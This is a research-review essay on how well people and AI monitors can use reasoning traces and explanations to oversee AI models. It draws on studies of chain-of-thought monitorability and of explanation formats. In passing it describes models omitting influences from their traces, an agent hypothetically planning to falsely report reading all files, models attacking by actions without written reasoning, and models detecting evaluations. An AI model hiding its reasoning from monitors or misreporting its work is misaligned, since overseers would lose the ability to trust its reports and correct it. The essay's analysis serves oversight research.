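People also use traces to decide whether to believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that models' solutions are not guaranteed to be correct. Users therefore have to decide for themselves, with the trace as one aid. This works only if a trace that looks sound reflects a sound derivation.

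Programs cannot check whether the reasoning in most traces is valid, because ordinary language is too imprecise. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated word problems with known exact solutions. One problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of ilea (parts of the intestine) and salivary glands in each manatee, and asks how many organs the marsh contains. A proper trace defines one quantity at a time, gives it a letter, and calculates it from quantities already defined. A program checks that each definition uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity the problem asks for.

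Suppose the trace uses w for the number of ilea in each manatee, Q for the number of salivary glands in each manatee, and A for the number of manatees. Each manatee then has Q + w organs. A model that writes A + w has mistakenly added the number of manatees to the number of ilea. The program rejects the trace for this, even though A and Q both equal 21 in this problem, so the sum and everything the model calculates from it are still correct.

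Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on such problems, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. On problems no longer than those in training, which had up to 15 operations, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs, so a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have approved them.

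They also trained models on bad traces. One model, trained on traces from other problems, never produced a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems of the lengths it had seen in training. Most of those correct answers were on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy fell to about 20%, not far above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. Another model was trained on traces with a tenth of the material shuffled. None of its traces passed the checks, but it answered 60% of the hardest problems correctly, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces.

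These models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and the problems are artificial, so the 31.6% rate can't be carried over to a commercial system. Puduppully and colleagues also don't measure faithfulness, and they accept that a model with an invalid trace may have done useful work internally. The warning about unfamiliar tasks still applies. The models had no incentive to hide anything and were trained only on valid traces, yet the link between right answers and valid traces weakened as the problems got harder. An overseer who learned to trust a model's traces on routine work would have been misled on the difficult cases, where the traces are most needed.

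### Reading for a stated intention

Traces can be worth reading even if they are incomplete explanations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring them for signs that a model intends to misbehave, even though some misbehaviour will get past the monitor. The researchers, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations, recommend using this monitoring alongside other safety methods.

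Looking for a stated intention is much easier than the task the 80 participants faced. Suppose the agent in the payments release writes in its trace, "Too many files left. I'll report that I read them all." The reviewer now has a reason to open the action log and count the files to find out whether the agent read them all, even if the sentence had no effect on what the agent did next. The reviewer doesn't have to work out which earlier sentence led the model to write this, or whether deleting it would change the recommendation.

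Reconstructing a model's process from its written reasoning demands far more of a reader than finding an intention there. The reader has to know which of several hundred sentences mattered, how they worked together, and whether something the model didn't write down mattered more. Overlooking one influence can make the whole account wrong. A reader looking for an intention can skip most of the trace and still succeed, as long as the incriminating sentence is there and the reader recognises it.

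The weakness of this method is that a clean trace proves little. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records are bad, that 12 of the bad ones contain an incriminating sentence, and that about 10 of the good ones contain something that looks like one. A record with such a sentence has a better than even chance of being bad, up from 2% before reading. Without one, the chance falls to about 0.8%, which is some reassurance, but eight of the 978 records with clean traces are still bad.

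How often models leave out what influenced them depends on the test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an April 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Du and colleagues cite two reports from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task.

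OpenAI has tested how well traces help detect misbehaviour. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by H × (1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything or approves everything scores zero. In the earlier worked example, the unaided reviewer would score 0.63 and the reviewer with the reassuring explanation would score 0.48.

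The monitor in the paper's main results was GPT-5 Thinking, a language model that doesn't tire however many traces it reads. A person might recognise an unusual plan that the monitor misses, but might also stop reading partway through a long trace. The scores show that the traces contained usable evidence, but they don't show how much of it human overseers would find.

A trace can also make detection worse. Exame reports a simulated security test by AISI in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it had only the action log, and 51% when it also had the full trace. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the change or give the number of records, so the figures should be treated with caution. The trace may have supplied a plausible reason for an action that looked bad without one.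 AISI also warns that models from the same family may miss the same problems, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models.

People may not react as this monitor did. Still, a reviewer could guard against the same mistake by judging the log before reading the trace. The reviewer could then use the trace to add suspicions, but would need evidence from the log to drop any. Whether reviewers would follow this procedure, and whether a full trace helps them more than a summary, are separate questions.

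### Are traces staying readable?

A reasoning trace could become less useful because people can no longer read it, or because it no longer contains what they are looking for. Measuring legibility addresses only the first problem, and researchers don't agree on how to do it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier definitions as inconsistent. Some researchers have asked people whether they can interpret a trace, while others have used an AI judge instead of a human reader. A strong judge may overestimate how legible a trace is to people, since it can fill in missing steps that a person could not.

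*CLORE* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning more efficient, averages three commercial models' estimates of the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant. The models are told to count corrupted text, nonsensical manipulation of symbols, garbled mixtures of languages, steps that nobody could interpret as part of a solution, and digressions unrelated to the problem. A clear digression therefore raises the score, as gibberish does, so the score isn't simply the share of text that a person would fail to understand.

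Training can make traces easier or harder to monitor. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that software can check, such as the solution to an equation. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed two small models through this kind of training in mathematics, coding, science and instruction following. Monitorability in one area was strongly correlated with monitorability in the others, which suggests a common factor. Training consistently strengthened that factor, but the overall pattern was complicated, so developers can't count on training to improve monitorability.

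Rewarding the trace itself is riskier, because a model that is marked down for writing about a forbidden shortcut may learn to leave the shortcut out of its trace and still use it. OpenAI tries to avoid grading traces for this reason, but has admitted doing so by accident while training several models before GPT-5.5. It found no clear fall in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concludes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

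Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The documentation for Astra reports a decline. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The remaining text may be as readable as before, so a human reader would probably not notice that information is missing.

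According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, some of Astra's successful attacks in simulated tests at the highest reasoning settings consisted entirely of actions, with no written reasoning for people to read. Models can also alter or shorten their reasoning in response to monitoring, which weakens any check that relies on it.

Results from tests may not carry over to ordinary use either. Exame reports that OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. In one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A reviewer who has practised on test traces would have seen such remarks far more often than they occur in real use.

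In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary by the Russian business outlet Инк, newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attribute the loss of transparency partly to greater capability, and also to model design, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A model that can do more of the work internally needs to write less of it down, so the written reasoning may keep getting less complete as models improve, even if no developer tries to shorten it.

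Developers can choose to avoid some of the loss. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace, and the smaller model is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power for the same result, and for a company that handles millions of requests, the longer traces mean higher costs and slower answers.

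## How much detail can a reviewer use?

A long reasoning trace may contain more evidence than a short one, but the reviewer still has to find it. Before language models wrote traces, researchers studied this problem with music recommenders, price estimates and simple games. They could vary the amount of detail without changing the system's behaviour, which is hard to do with a language model.

### What earlier experiments found

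In *Too much, too little, or just right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the parts of the system it covers, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. Suppose the payments agent relied mostly on test results and slightly on a developer's comment. A note that mentions only the test results is sound but incomplete, while a note that mentions both and claims they counted equally is more complete but less sound.

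Completeness mattered more. Certain kinds of extra information helped participants build accurate mental models of how the system worked and made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading. Participants understood which features the recommender used better than they understood how it combined them. The study was qualitative, so designers can't use it to determine how much detail is enough. Some of the same researchers later recommended complete explanations but warned against overwhelming the user.

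Some kinds of detail slow readers down more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Introducing more new concepts added around 20 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while making the rules longer added around 10. Repeating a condition in several rules added a few seconds at most. Naming a concept and defining it on its own line added about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, compared with writing the condition out wherever it applied.

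None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but that is weak evidence that complexity is harmless. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also kept only 367 of 900 recruits, excluding nearly all the others for failing practice questions. The results therefore leave out the people most likely to be confused by the rules.

A much larger study did find harm. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people across four experiments estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those estimates no more closely than people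 who saw only the eight-fact model's estimates, even though following the model would have improved their accuracy.

Seeing the model's formula made one large mistake harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this estimate than those who couldn't. The formula contained everything participants needed to spot the problem, and the researchers had used it to choose an apartment that the model would overvalue.

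This probably happened for two reasons. Participants had just predicted the model's estimate, and those with the formula predicted it well, so they had an overly high number in front of them when they gave their own estimate. They also had more figures to look at and may not have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment dropped the prediction step and the harm remained, so participants anchoring on their own predictions can't fully explain the harm. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

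The harm was also absent in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they learned there was a model. This further supports having reviewers judge a case before they read the explanation. The warning message is harder to put into practice, because a person or system has to identify the unusual cases.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* that detail can improve one kind of understanding and interfere with another. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent choose which object a tank should attack in a simple game. One group saw maps of which objects had most influenced the agent, a second saw bars showing the points it expected to gain or lose from each choice, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

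Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Only those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The bars also helped some people find a flaw in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

At three of the 14 moves where people predicted what the agent would do next, however, those with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. At one of these moves, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while one with both tried to weigh several factors and chose wrongly. Chance alone would put the groups in that order at about one of the 14 moves, so the pattern is only suggestive. The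 evidence on effort is stronger. People with both explanations felt 0.59 standard deviations more time pressure than the separate effects of the maps and bars would predict, but they also had up to four rows of maps to study instead of one.

### An answer, a summary or the full trace

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the formats that today's reviewers are likely to see. The researchers gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI model at least once per problem and could ask it follow-up questions. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time, and did not tell participants how reliable it was.

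One group saw only the AI's answer, and another saw the answer with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to see the answer. The researchers had predicted that both the summary and the full trace would improve accuracy.

| | Answer only (187 people) | Summary (189) | Full trace (183) | Variation explained by format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
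| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 | 5.2% |
| Participants' estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 | 2.1% |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 | 0.3% (not significant) |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 | 1.8% |

The full-trace group solved fewer problems than the other two, averaging 0.54 standard deviations below the answer-only group and 0.48 below the summary group. All three groups still did better than the AI alone. These totals don't distinguish overreliance from self-reliance.

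All three groups were overconfident. People estimated that they had solved about eight problems whichever format they saw, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores. Their average confidence was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on problems they got right than on those they got wrong, and that gap did not differ significantly between formats. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25. All three groups had worse average scores than this, and the full-trace group had the worst, at 0.34.

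The result for full traces may reflect more than the amount of text, because the full-trace group saw a different model's work. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the answers and summaries, but OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, but one may have written more clearly or made its wrong answers more convincing.

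The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it gave people time to form their own view before they saw the answer. But participants could also skip the answer and rely on what they had taken from the trace. The experiment can't separate the effects of the trace's length, the model and the button.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers avoids these problems because GPT-5 wrote both and nobody had to press a button. Summaries raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations but left accuracy almost unchanged. Given the group sizes, summaries are unlikely to have helped people get more than about a quarter of a problem more right out of ten. The AI was wrong half the time, so there was little reason to trust it more.

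Participants' comments suggest why the reasoning helped them so little. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group used the AI mainly as a source of answers. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text too long or confusing. Some participants had the model shorten the trace, including one who asked it to "dumb it down".

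Each LSAT problem had one right answer, and the participants were members of the public who were not responsible for the outcome. A professional reviewer may read more carefully but may also have hundreds of cases to review. The 39 participants who had taken the LSAT before scored slightly lower than the rest (5.56 against 5.95), though the study was not designed to compare the two groups.

### Ratings of raw traces

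When people have to judge a raw trace itself, they do notice that it is hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people and showed each person five questions about when events happened, along with the answers and one kind of reasoning. A quarter of them saw raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. The others saw summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the answer, or short derivations that a program built from the relevant facts.

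Raw traces came last on every measure of clarity. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at an average of 3.46 for raw traces and 4.55 for summaries. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for raw traces and 2.87 for summaries. The researchers tested statistical significance only for the differences between raw traces and the program's derivations, which were significant on every measure.

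The researchers trained four small models on each kind of reasoning, and three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw traces. Text that is tiring for people to read can therefore still be useful for training a model. Developers who want both good training data and readable explanations may need to write the explanations separately.

These ratings don't test understanding, because nobody in the study had to find an error or decide whether to accept an answer. A correct trace also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a later paper on the same research, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2026), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems.

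*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several formats for presenting a model's reasoning and found that people's ratings of a format can differ greatly from their performance with it. The format that received the most votes as best for critical evaluation (16 of 50) had one of the highest false-alarm rates. The least structured format, in which the model wrote out its steps, gave the best overall results. People may feel that they are checking more thoroughly when a format divides the reasoning into parts.

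The two studies of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI traces seem to have conflicting results on workload. Participants found raw traces exhausting in the rating study, but full traces didn't raise reported workload in the LSAT experiment. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since rating a trace requires reading it, while someone solving a problem can skim or ignore the trace. If so, an unchanged workload score isn't evidence that reviewers can cope with long traces, because they may not have read them.

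### Why extra detail can get in the way

Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, has room for only a few items. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven. A single item can contain a lot of information if the reader already knows it. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This may explain why new concepts slowed people so much in the experiment with aliens. A newly defined term is not yet a familiar unit, so the reader has to remember the definition or go back to it.

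Expertise changes how much detail a reader can take in. An experienced payments engineer may read "the batch is only partly authorised" as one familiar fault, while a newcomer has to work out what a batch is, what authorisation does and which accounts it missed. The newcomer needs explanations that may only slow the engineer down. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

Hunting for missing information, or working out which part of an explanation matters, also takes attention away from the problem itself. Anderson and colleagues describe this effort as extraneous load. Long traces create a lot of it. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* found traces repetitive and poorly organised, and struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some looked first at the model's plan, others at its assumptions or results,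 so two reviewers with the same trace might check quite different parts of it. Detailed action logs pose a similar problem.

Fluent writing can hide the difficulty of a text because people tend to take ease of reading as a sign that they have understood. Fernandes and colleagues think this explains much of the overconfidence in their experiment. People who found the AI more interesting and exciting to use overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers controlled for trust. But both measures came from the same session, and believing they had done well may have made people enjoy the tool more.

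The scores also only partly fit this account. If full traces had made people feel cleverer, the group that saw them should have estimated its own performance higher than the answer-only group did, but the two groups' estimates matched. The full-trace group was more overconfident because it solved fewer problems and didn't notice. Fluency might explain why people didn't notice, but something else must explain why they solved fewer, such as distraction, the different model or the hidden answer.

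### What a summary leaves out

A summary leaves the reviewer less to read and search through, but its writer decides what matters before the reviewer sees anything. Suppose that in one step of a 300-step trace, the payments agent notices that the batch entry point checks the first account, and the agent assumes that the others are covered. The summary's writer might report only that the agent reviewed authorisation and found no problems. That summary would be short, clear and consistent with the trace's conclusion, but the reviewer couldn't use it to find the mistake.

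People are poor at noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on deliberately flawed reasoning. They missed the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of cases where a step had been left out, compared with 14.5% where the reasoning contained a contradiction. Readers may fill a gap with whatever makes the argument work, as they do in ordinary conversation. The flaws were in the reasoning itself, but a summary that drops a step leaves the same kind of gap.

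Whether a summary is still the better choice depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to check 100 records, and reading a full trace takes 12 minutes while reading a summary takes one. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of the faults that appear in what they read, and that half of the summaries of bad records include the faulty step. The reviewer could then read 40 full traces and catch 32% of all the bad records, or read all 100 summaries and catch 40%.

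If the summaries preserved the faulty step in fewer than 40% of cases, full traces would be better. The reviewer could also combine the two. Reading every summary takes 100 minutes, which leaves time for 31 full traces. Even if the reviewer picks those 31 at random, the share of bad records caught rises to about 52%. These figures are invented, and the 80% is probably too generous for a 300-step trace, but the calculation shows what an organisation would need to measure, especially how often its summaries keep the faulty step. Ratings of how clear the summaries are don't measure this.

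Reviewers may be able to use more detail if it is shown in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared short and detailed explanations of the data behind a model. When all the detail appeared at once, people did not consistently write better critiques than those who had only a summary. When they could open it step by step, they took in much more material and reported about the same mental effort as the summary groups. Participants still preferred the summaries, which felt more comfortable to use.

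This arrangement works only if the reviewer opens the right part. In the payments case, the summary describes authorisation as fine, so the reviewer has a reason not to open that part. A reviewer who already knows that batch authorisation is a common source of faults might open it anyway. To avoid relying on that knowledge, the organisation could require reviewers to read the full record for certain high-risk steps, regardless of the summary.

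## Do people with AI training read explanations better than novices?

Experience building machine-learning models seems to help people read the charts used to explain them. Model builders know how models tend to go wrong, and they have probably seen the standard charts before. But many data scientists still misunderstand the charts, and AI training can itself create misplaced confidence.

### Novices who trust the charts, experts who skim them

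*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji et al., 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored data about Titanic passengers. A model used facts such as sex, age and ticket class to predict whether each passenger had survived. To understand the model, participants could use SHAP, a tool that compares one prediction with the model's average prediction and divides the difference among the inputs. If the average predicted chance of survival is 38% and one woman's is 70%, SHAP might add 30 percentage points for her sex and 10 for her first-class ticket, and subtract 8 for her age.

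These figures describe the model's predictions, not what happened in the shipwreck. If the model has learned something false, SHAP divides up the false prediction in the same way, though a careful reader may notice an implausible contribution. The simplest SHAP charts have one bar for each input. Collaris, Liang and colleagues note in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that the more advanced charts also show how the contributions add up, but may be less simple.

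Participants thought aloud as they worked. They had a tutorial and a set of charts, and could write their own code. At the end they answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the charts, using SHAP or any other method they liked.

The experts started by considering what the data was for and formed their own hypotheses. One wanted to know whether a passenger's cabin was related to ticket class. They typically studied one SHAP chart, skimmed the similar ones, and often ran their own code to check an assumption. The novices moved quickly from the data to the charts. They worked out what the colours and axes meant, went back to the same charts several times, and often gave a chart as their only reason for an answer.

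Both approaches led to mistakes. Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth. The charts showed that women were more likely to survive than men, and one novice read them correctly. Another remembered a chart as showing the opposite, and took a single prediction as confirmation.

Several experts also mistakenly blamed SHAP for odd results in some charts, and relied on it less. The results were odd because the model had fitted unusual cases in the data too closely. Only two of the 12 experts recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that the charts had helped to reveal it. An overseer who wrongly blames the tool misses a useful warning about the data or the model.

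Experience didn't guarantee that people understood the tool, either. After the tutorial, one expert still wondered whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is the amount an input contributes to one prediction, while a slope is how much the prediction changes when the input changes.

The groups also preferred different charts. Experts liked dense charts that let them look for patterns themselves, and distrusted the simple bar charts. Novices liked the bar charts and found the dense ones cluttered. They misread the dense charts at first but became more accurate during sessions of little more than an hour. Practice with a tool may therefore close part of the gap.

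Because the two groups made different kinds of mistakes, Naqvi and colleagues suggest that the groups could check each other's work. Each person would write down an interpretation before any discussion, so that the experts' doubts about the tool didn't influence the novices too early. This proposal is untested, as all the participants worked alone.

### Why 23 people can't show which group is better

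The novices answered 80.9% of the closing questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. That gap amounts to two-thirds of one question, which is too small to conclude that novices read explanations better. The two groups' confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 out of 7 for novices and 6.1 for experts.

Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 16 to 17 percentage points. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point advantage for novices to an 8-point advantage for experts. Researchers would need about 100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of the size observed. Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test; they designed the study mainly to observe how people work.

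The paper attributes the scores more to different styles of analysis than to ability. This is plausible because the novices had studied the charts closely and many of the questions were about the charts. But the gap may be due to chance, so it doesn't need an explanation. The questions also cover only part of an overseer's job. Someone who has examined the data and decided that the model is unsound may still have forgotten what a colour on a chart meant.

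The way participants were divided into experts and novices is also a problem. They took a published AI literacy test with 31 questions. The researchers planned to class people who scored 33% to 66% as novices and those who scored at least 67% as experts, but could reclassify them after an interview about their experience. They say they rarely did this. Yet in their list of participants, seven of the 11 novices scored above the expert threshold, and one of the 12 experts scored only 45%. One novice scored 93.55%, the same as the highest-scoring expert.

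The interviews may well have been a better guide to expertise than a multiple-choice test, which can miss practical skill. But other researchers can't easily reproduce a grouping that depends on the interviewers' judgement. The experts and novices also differed less than their labels suggest. All the participants were aged 21 to 30, half of the experts had at most 15 months of job experience, and the novices already knew something about machine learning. The study therefore provides little evidence about veteran engineers or the general public.

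### Who counts as an expert?

Naqvi and colleagues had to recruit twice. They first advertised on LinkedIn and on machine-learning forums on Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on the literacy test. In the interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study, so the researchers discarded the whole round.

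People in that round also rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. Almost everyone gave themselves high ratings, so the researchers couldn't use the ratings to tell experts from novices and dropped the questionnaire. For the second round, they advertised through university newsletters, industry groups and personal contacts. They received 290 responses, of which 108 met the requirements, and 23 people completed the study.

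Studies that recruit openly online and rely on self-reported expertise may have the same problem undetected. Suppose true experts get 80% of answers right and novices 60%. If half of the people in the "expert" group are really novices, that group averages 70%, and the measured advantage of expertise falls from 20 points to 10. A small study could then easily find no difference. A null result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers checked their participants' expertise.

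Verification can make a sample less varied, because people recruited through universities and personal contacts are likely to resemble one another. Of the 23 participants, 21 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

### Earlier evidence on data scientists

Data scientists had trouble with SHAP in an earlier study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a model built to be easy to read, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP with a more complex model. The task contained six problems like those practitioners had described in earlier interviews.

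| Problem | How it appeared in the task | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38 replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Old data | The data came from 1994 | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" counted as different employers | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
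| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours fell into broad bands such as 30 to 60 | 3 |
| Too little evidence | Participants had to suggest improvements from only 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Ten people questioned the age of the data, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the model would still work. Participants caught the four flaws hidden in the data columns only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

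The false ages made the predicted income jump at age 38. One participant noticed the jump and couldn't explain it, but decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The agreement didn't justify this confidence, because the test and the model both used the altered ages. Running one's own analysis helps only if that analysis could reveal the fault.

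Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw doctored charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but did not rate it significantly less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

When asked what the score on a chart's axis meant, only 2% to 6% of participants described it accurately, depending on the type of chart. Roughly half showed no understanding of it, and many of them thought it was the model's prediction or the correct answer.

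People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, answered more of the factual questions about the charts correctly. Those with longer experience also rated the model less ready for deployment. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and some of the links were weak. Experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's confidence in the explanations and 7% in their confidence in the model.

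The lower ratings may also reflect general suspicion rather than better judgement, because nobody in the survey saw a sound model. Individual answers varied a good deal. One participant with two months of experience worried about the jump in income in the late thirties, while another with four years found nothing wrong with the doctored charts.

### Different reasons for the same mistake

AI training can change why people trust an explanation without making their trust more justified. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no AI background watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in plain English, another just announced each move, and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

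The numbers were estimates of the future reward from each possible move. They could show which move had the highest estimate, but not why it was highest. Participants didn't know what the numbers stood for or which number belonged to which move.

The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Some of the online workers took the fact that they couldn't understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was more intelligent. As a group, though, the online workers preferred the announcements on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

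The course helped a small minority of students work out that the robot chose the move with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers represented rewards. Familiarity with algorithms seems to have led the others to expect the numbers to be useful. A reviewer with AI training might likewise assume that a confidence score or a chart of internal activity contains the answer because it looks technical.

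Ehsan and colleagues screened participants for AI knowledge more strictly than most studies do. The students had to do well on a knowledge test and report at least some knowledge of AI, while the online workers had to report no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education, but the effect of AI training is still hard to separate from the effects of programming experience and of studying at a large research university. Participants only ranked the robots and gave their reasons, so the study doesn't show how well they understood the robots' explanations.

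Preference also differed from performance in a 2021 experiment by Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues. Schmude and colleagues report that lay users in the experiment preferred visual explanations but performed better with text. They describe the comparison as one between experts and lay users but don't specify the experts' field. The field matters because AI training, knowledge of the subject or practice with charts could each help people read a chart well, and a designer would need to respond differently to each. The novices in the Titanic study liked bar charts, but nobody tested whether they would have done better with a written explanation.

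### When guidance gets in the way

Educational psychologists use the term "expertise reversal effect" for cases where guidance that helps novices hinders experienced people. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named the effect in 2003. In earlier experiments with electrical trainees, beginners learned more from circuit diagrams that included written explanations, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone.

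The usual explanation is that experienced trainees must still read the text and match it to what they know, which takes up working memory they could have used on the circuit.

To test for this effect in AI explanations, researchers would have to give novices and experts a task with and without the guidance. Suppose the guidance raised novices from 50% to 70% correct and lowered experts from 85% to 75%. That would be a reversal, even though the experts would still score higher. If the experts had stayed at 85%, the guidance would merely have been useless to them.

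The Titanic study doesn't test the effect, though its results may resemble it. All 23 participants had the same tutorial and charts, so nobody knows how the experts would have done without them. The experts may have lost marks because the charts distracted them or because they skimmed the charts. A designer would remove material in the first case and encourage people to read it in the second. Ehsan and colleagues showed several formats to both groups, but rankings don't measure whether a format made anyone perform worse.

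Naqvi and colleagues cite studies with differing results. In a 2019 study by James Schaffer and colleagues, explanations helped mainly people who were unfamiliar with the task, which fits at least the milder form of the effect. A 2021 comparison by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found explanations more effective when people had relevant background knowledge. Both findings could be right if an explanation works best when it adds something new in terms the reader already understands. Both concern familiarity with the task or its subject, so they don't show how much guidance someone with AI training needs.

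### Does AI training help with written reasoning?

There is less evidence on written reasoning than on charts. Much of what experienced data scientists know about SHAP, such as what its scores represent, doesn't help them read a reasoning trace in English. Their training might still help if it made them doubt that a fluent account describes how the model reached its answer.

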